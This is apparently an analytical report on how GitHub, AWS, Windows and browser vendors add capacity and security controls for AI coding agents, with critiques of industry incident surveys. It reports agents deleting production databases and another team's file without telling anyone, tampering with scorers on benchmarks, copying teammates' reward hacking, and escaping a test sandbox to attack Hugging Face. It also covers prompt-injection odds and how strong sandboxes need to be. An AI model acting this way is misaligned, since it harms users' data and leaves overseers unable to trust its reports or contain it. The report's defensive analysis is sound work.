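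GitHub had already started work on some of these protections. In August, it reported that overload protection for Git let it serve 6.4% more traffic while cutting the longest delay by 78%. It also used load-shedding controls at the edge of its network during the month's outages. A Copilot failure on 27 August was milder. At the worst point, more than half of requests to one AI model, Kimi K3, failed, but users who had let Copilot choose a model noticed nothing because it sent their requests to a different one.

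Several kinds of control can keep agents from overloading a platform:

| Control | How it works | Example at GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Caps how much one user or agent may do | Maintainers can limit how many pull requests certain users have open |
| Spending budget | Ends a run when it reaches a set cost | Agentic Workflows has a default limit of $10 a run |
| Back-off | Makes a program wait longer after each failure | GitHub is reviewing these delays in its gateways and client software |
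| Retry budget | Caps retries as a share of normal requests | GitHub began applying these between its own services after the August outages |
| Priority class | Rejects less urgent requests first | GitHub has not announced separate classes for agents |
| Circuit breaker | Cuts incoming work automatically when a system shows strain | GitHub planned one for Actions after 26 August |

With back-off, a program might wait one second after the first failure, then two, four and eight. Each wait should also vary at random, or thousands of programs that failed together will all retry at the same time. A retry budget sets a firmer limit. If the Copilot token service normally received 8,000 requests a second and its clients kept to a 10% budget, retries could raise the total to at most 8,800.

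Back-off and retry budgets work only if the client software follows them, and VS Code did not. A platform that hosts agents from many makers can't rely on every harness to follow them, so it also needs quotas enforced on its own servers. Maintainers have a similar problem when agents send them too many contributions. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) presents the limit on open pull requests as a way to help communities strained by a rapid rise in contributions.

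Priority classes are harder to apply to agents. If an agent uses a developer's access token, GitHub cannot delay the agent's routine clean-up while letting the developer's urgent repair through. Separate identities would help, but the platform would also need to know how urgent each task is, because an agent repairing a broken payment system should probably come before a person browsing old issues. If agents could declare the urgency themselves, many would presumably claim their tasks were urgent, and the platform would have to limit how much high-priority work each customer could request.

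### Added capacity and the record since August

Between the spring and 20 August, GitHub installed more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage. By late October, the total for the year was 4 million cores and 160 petabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. GitHub's own data centres had run out of power for more machines, so it sped up its move to Azure. Azure carried 12% of the platform's load in May and about 58% in August. In its July availability report, GitHub (2026) expected to move the main site's traffic out of its own data centres by the end of the year.

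Traffic that changes data is harder to move than traffic that only reads it. GitHub can serve reads from copies of a database, but changes must go through a primary database, and GitHub did not run a primary database from Azure until 11 August. Agents create many changes because every commit they push is one. Celenza (2026) warns in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* that growth in these changes can strain systems that all repositories share.

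Some improvements only delay the next capacity shortage. In August, GitHub moved a third of Actions jobs away from a crowded group of servers, which cut peak processor use in the servers' cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub estimated that the move gave it three more months. If the cache's load had grown as fast as commits, the gain would have lasted little more than one month, so GitHub evidently expected the load to grow more slowly.

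The number of incidents has not fallen steadily. GitHub (2026) lists between two and six a month from October 2025 to March 2026, then ten in April. There were nine in May, eight in July and five in August. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists only two for September, even though commits that month were more than five times their level a year earlier. This suggests that the new capacity helped, but Oleksy reported eight incidents again for October.

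These counts are a poor measure of severity, since three of August's five incidents lasted more than seven hours. They also leave out many smaller problems. CyberInsider reports 26 incidents for July, while GitHub's monthly report lists eight. According to *Is GitHub Cooked?*, Actions was available 98.21% of the time over a year, so it was disrupted for about six and a half days. A company that releases software only through Actions should therefore set up another way to publish urgent fixes.

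### When many agents share one repository

A much smaller system can struggle if all its agents work on the same code. At one AI company, merges into a shared codebase rose from 2,500 a day in the spring to more than 30,000 by September (Rojas, 2026, *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*). Its engineers spent five months building a replacement for Git. The company's traffic was less than 1% of GitHub's, which averaged about 3.5 million merged pull requests a day over the year to September. But GitHub can spread its traffic over millions of repositories, while changes to a single branch have to be merged one at a time, so adding servers does little to shorten the wait.

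GitHub is rebuilding its own storage for the same reason. According to *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026), the new design should let thousands of agents push to one repository at once. GitHub has already copied almost all of its repositories to Azure, and *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) describes a method for moving the rest.

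GitHub promises that the rebuilt system will accept changes up to 35 times as fast. In *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, Smith (2026) expects the delay to move to build pipelines and human reviewers. A company can rent more machines to run its tests, but it cannot add experienced reviewers as quickly. Agents' pull requests may also take longer to check, because about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. A team may therefore need to cap its agents' open pull requests at the number its reviewers can read.

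## Whether controls arrive later than agents

GitHub added much of its new capacity after traffic had outgrown its existing capacity. Similarly, controls for agents have often arrived a year or two after the agents themselves. The exceptions are mostly controls that a vendor built for its own agent.

### A timeline of agents and controls

The table compares the month when ordinary customers could first use an agent with the months when the platform's owner announced a control made for agents and made it generally available. An agent counts as available from its preview, because people used previews for real work. The gaps are counted from the agent's month to each of the control's two months.

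| Platform and agents | First widely available agent | First agent-specific control announced | Control generally available | Gaps | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines: GitHub's own agent | Copilot coding agent, May 2025 | Copilot's firewall, by July 2025 | Part of the agent | Two months at most | Yes |
| Pipelines: other makers' agents | Claude Code's GitHub action, May 2025 | GitHub Agentic Workflows, February 2026 | October 2026 | 9 and 17 months | No |
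| Clouds: customers' agents on AWS | Agents for Amazon Bedrock, November 2023 | AgentCore Identity, July 2025 | October 2025 | 20 and 23 months | Yes, on AgentCore |
| Browsers: Chrome's own agent | Auto browse, January 2026 | Agent Origin Sets, December 2025 | Part of the agent | None; announced a month early | Yes |
| Operating systems: Windows's own agent | Copilot Actions, October 2025 | Agent accounts, October 2025 | Still a preview when last reported | None to the announcement | No; the agent is off too |
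| Operating systems: other makers' agents | Claude Code, May 2025 | MXC, June 2026 | October 2026 | 13 and 17 months | No |

A vendor that makes both the agent and the platform can design them together, and it would probably take most of the blame for an accident. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser with limits on what the agent could do to files and extensions.

GitHub and Windows both took 17 months to add controls for other companies' agents, and the new controls protect only the projects and agent makers that adopt them. Chrome's origin sets restrict Google's agent but not a rival agent that runs as an extension. The AWS gap is longer but less worrying, because the early Bedrock agents could call only the functions a developer had set up for them and ran under an ordinary AWS role that the customer could restrict.

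Some useful general controls existed before the agents. GitHub made the pipeline token read-only by default for new repositories 27 months before Copilot's agent appeared. But GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target` was due 19 months after the agent, and neither scoped secrets nor the egress firewall appeared to have shipped by early December 2026.

### How many agents are in use

Figures for general AI use help little here because they include anyone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email, and that chatbot may have no access to anything else.

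The best evidence comes from platform counts, which don't depend on people's memory. GitHub detected agents behind more than 40% of new pull requests in September 2026, and Silverfort found agent identities at slightly more than half of the organisations it examined. Neither figure covers business as a whole.

Surveys cover more kinds of work but are less reliable. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, 43% of organisations reported that more than half of their employees regularly use agents. The respondents were IT and security staff estimating their colleagues' use, and some may have counted chat assistants as agents.

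The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) found that only 13% of organisations reported fully autonomous agents. Another 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, while 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. About two-thirds therefore let agents act without approval at least some of the time.

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, claims that over 3 million agents work inside corporations. Its announcement of a product for governing them gives the number as nearly 3 million, at large American and British firms. The company presumably scaled this up from a survey, and respondents may differ on whether ten copies of one program are one agent or ten. SidClaw's *88% of orgs had AI agent incidents* quotes another Gravitee finding, that 80.9% of technical teams have moved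 past planning into testing or production. In that figure, a two-week trial counts the same as an agent in daily use.

### What the incident surveys counted

The same three surveys produced widely quoted incident rates. A company that sells protection for agents paid for each survey.

| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | Organisations with an incident in the past year | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
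| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 technology managers, December 2025 | 88% | A security or data privacy incident, "experienced or suspected" |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Token Security, which also helped write the questions | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 65% | An incident related to an AI agent |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Zenity, which also helped write the questions | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | 47% | A security incident involving an AI agent |

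The rate is 41 percentage points lower with the narrowest wording than with the broadest. The surveys also differ in their respondents and dates, but the wording probably explains a good part of the gap. Gravitee's wording includes suspected cases, and its examples range from deleted databases to agents that acted on outdated information, which could arguably include a sales assistant that quoted last month's price.

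Gravitee's 88% figure has also become confused as others repeated it. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes 500 American and 250 British respondents at firms with at least 250 employees. Claw Times gives the sample as 919 and lists the 88% among the results of a different survey, by VentureBeat. The security company NeuralTrust has published *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), which has almost the same title as Gravitee's report but is based on 160 security and data leaders.

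The surveys for Token Security and Zenity need careful reading as well. Token Security's release gives a figure of 61% for data exposure, apparently as a share of the 65% of organisations that had an incident. If so, about 40% of all organisations had data exposed (0.65 × 0.61). Nobody in that survey reported an incident without a material effect on the business, which is surprising, since most security teams deal with many harmless incidents. In Zenity's survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said agents never did. But Zenity's chief executive called such violations routine at nine in ten organisations, a figure that seems to include everyone who did not answer "never".

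The answers about identity practice are more believable, because a manager can check whether a procedure exists. Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. In Zenity's survey, only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which the identity company Strata commissioned, also describes a growing gap between the use of agents and companies' readiness for them.

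Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathered 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub issues and online forums. A language model rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the reports, and people who post about an agent are not a representative sample. Even so, the ratings are a reason not to treat 88% as the share of companies that have suffered serious harm.

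### The case for waiting

One response to the late controls is for companies to wait until platforms catch up. Waiting means some months without faster work, but it reduces the risk of a failure like the one at PocketOS, which lost its production database in nine seconds. By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository, including an agent, can still start its pipelines. All six browser tools that LayerX tested leaked sensitive data. In the opinion piece *A live operational risk*, Wilson (2026) argues that companies have written policies for AI but do not enforce them.

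Many of the warnings come from companies that sell a remedy, including Gravitee, Token Security, Zenity, Keycard and StepSecurity. They rarely recommend waiting to deploy agents, since a customer without agents has no use for their products. But the academic researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users to avoid agentic browsers for now, so the argument does not depend on vendors' marketing.

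Waiting would not have prevented some of the worst losses, though. AWS already offered a setting that would have protected DataTalks.Club's database from deletion, and Railway already offered narrower tokens. A company that waited a year but still didn't use these controls would have had the same accident. It is also unclear when the wait should end, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

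Employees may not wait for controls either. In the Token Security survey, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they did not know about. Token Security sells tools for finding such agents, so it benefits from a high number. Even so, a ban would be hard to enforce on programs that any developer can download.

The argument for waiting is much more convincing for particular jobs. A company has good reason to wait before giving an agent production credentials, or before giving an agent that responds to strangers access to private code. It has little reason to delay an agent that proposes patches and runs without access to secrets.

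### Old failures of access management

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Plenty of evidence from the past two years supports this. The tj-actions attackers didn't need AI. The agents at Replit and PocketOS could reach live data they didn't need, and the default accounts that Unit 42 examined at Google and AWS had access too broad for any program. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include the identity company Okta, take a similar view of identity standards.

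A company can act on this view today. Separate databases, narrow tokens and a backup in another account would have prevented or greatly reduced most of the losses described earlier, and none of these measures requires a product made for agents.

It fits less well when the task requires the dangerous access. The agent that sent a resignation letter needed to read and write email. Narrower permissions also did little to protect rows in the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, because an agent that is allowed to delete rows can delete the wrong ones. Access management can limit where an agent makes mistakes, but it can't detect mistakes among the actions it permits.

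The complaints in Reward Hacking in the Wild support the same conclusion. The classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, meaning that the agent did more than the user wanted, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 1.4% as misuse of credentials. One report can have several labels. Many overeager agents presumably had valid access. Tighter access would have reduced the harm in some of these cases, but agents would still have rewritten files that nobody had asked them to change.

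Existing tools can only help if someone uses them. Companies have struggled for decades to remove unused accounts and excessive permissions, even when most accounts belonged to people. An agent makes this neglect more dangerous because it can find and use a forgotten token within seconds.

### Protection in the model and the harness

The third position is that protection belongs mainly in the model and the software around it. Only these parts of the system have access to the user's request. A model can usually distinguish a resignation letter from an out-of-office reply, which a firewall cannot do. Agent makers have also moved faster than platforms, with OpenAI and Anthropic building sandboxes before Windows had a general release of its own.

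Models' resistance to attack has improved, too. OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness against indirect prompt injection for its GPT-6 Sol model, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If that means each attack has a 2.87% chance of success, and if the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 24 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once:

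1 − 0.9713^24 ≈ 0.50

An attacker can easily post 24 comments, so even this score leaves work for the platform.

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but agents also misbehave without one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

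Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. The table gives the average share of runs with cheating for some of the models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
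| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters. Customers can choose a model, but GitHub, AWS and Windows have to host agents built on any of these models, including older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and some companies will keep using Opus 5 for months because their software depends on it.

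The models' exact ranking is less certain than the overall spread in their rates. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, overlaps with the rates of several other models. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, so no single score identifies a safe model. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

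A model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore not hold when a company runs 50 of them on a shared codebase.

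Fixed rules helped more than instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that telling models not to cheat on security exercises reduced cheating considerably but did not end it, and made some models cheat more. In an experiment published by the company Cogent, five leading models were told to cheat, and a single fixed policy that checked their tool calls cut successful cheats by about 79% (Dang, *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*).

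Dang concludes that protection has to be outside the model. But the harness is also outside the model and normally runs the tool calls, so his result supports half of the third position. The harness is a good place for such a rule if the agent's commands can't alter it, but on a developer's laptop, the operating system or another machine has to prevent such changes.

A good model and harness reduce how often something goes wrong, and the platform's controls limit the damage when it does, so neither can replace the other. Which a company should work on first probably depends on the agent. An agent on a weak model needs a better model first, but if the model is already strong and the agent has a production password, the company should start by removing that password.

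### How strong a sandbox has to be

The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into its most secure simulated company network in every completed run.

This does not show how often an agent would escape from a sandbox, because a company network is not one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But Faisal recounts a real escape in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test got out of an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

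Designers have mostly built agent sandboxes to contain mistakes and malicious packages. They now have to allow for an agent that can search for flaws in the sandbox itself, persistently and at low cost. In GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A process sandbox is a weak barrier against that kind of search because it shares the computer's kernel. At a minimum, an agent with this ability needs its own virtual machine, with a firewall outside it and no valuable credentials inside. Since the attack took hours, an alarm that someone responds to would also help.

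Companies often keep the same sandbox when they upgrade their model, so it may be too weak for the new agent. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Most agents will never try to escape, and ordinary customers use models with their safeguards on, so running every simple task, such as correcting spelling, in a micro-VM would be excessive.

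### Why controls ship late or switched off

Compatibility is the best-documented reason that controls arrive late. A strict default breaks some customers' work on the day it takes effect. GitHub therefore exempted older repositories from read-only tokens and delayed the `pull_request_target` block. Customers don't complain about a weak default until an attack, and then they bear most of the loss.

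Controls also cost money to run. A request filter has to decrypt and inspect every connection, and a micro-VM uses memory for each task. Support staff have to help customers whose agents the filter has blocked. On a free service, no customer pays for any of this. GitHub's engineers were also dealing with rapidly growing traffic, which probably left them less time for the security roadmap.

Liability is harder to document, but the PocketOS deletion shows why it is difficult to assign. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the harness, the customer created the token and left it in a file, and Railway's API deleted the volume without a delay. Any of the four could have prevented the loss, so each could reasonably blame another. Vendors can also protect themselves with a warning. For example, AWS told customers not to use its automatic roles in production but left the roles in place.

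Turning a control on by default may increase a vendor's responsibility, because customers will expect it to work. Microsoft's June warning that MXC was not a security boundary was honest, and it also reduced Microsoft's responsibility to developers if the sandbox failed.

Finally, vendors can charge for controls. GitHub limits its package firewall and the evaluate mode for execution protections to Enterprise Cloud, and Google sells data-loss rules for Chrome's agent as part of Chrome Enterprise Premium. Okta's *Survey* of business software buyers found that 98% would consider agent controls when renewing a contract, but only 17% called them a significant requirement. Most of the rest said the controls would count strongly in a product's favour. Okta sells identity products for agents and used these answers to encourage software makers to support its protocol. Still, the answers may help explain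 why a vendor might prefer to sell a control as an extra. Buyers also don't seem settled on what they want. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, a June 2026 survey of 107 organisations, found that they were satisfied with their controls but were already preparing to replace them.

Enterprise pricing excludes some of the projects that most need protection. Volunteers maintain many of the packages and actions that large companies depend on. A company can buy every available control for its own pipelines and still install a package from a project that has none.

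Vendors have overcome these obstacles more quickly after public incidents than through their roadmaps. Replit separated its databases after Lemkin's loss, and Railway closed the gap in its deletion delay after the PocketOS incident, although another customer had already reported it. Railway could evidently have fixed it earlier, but did so only once more people had heard about the problem.
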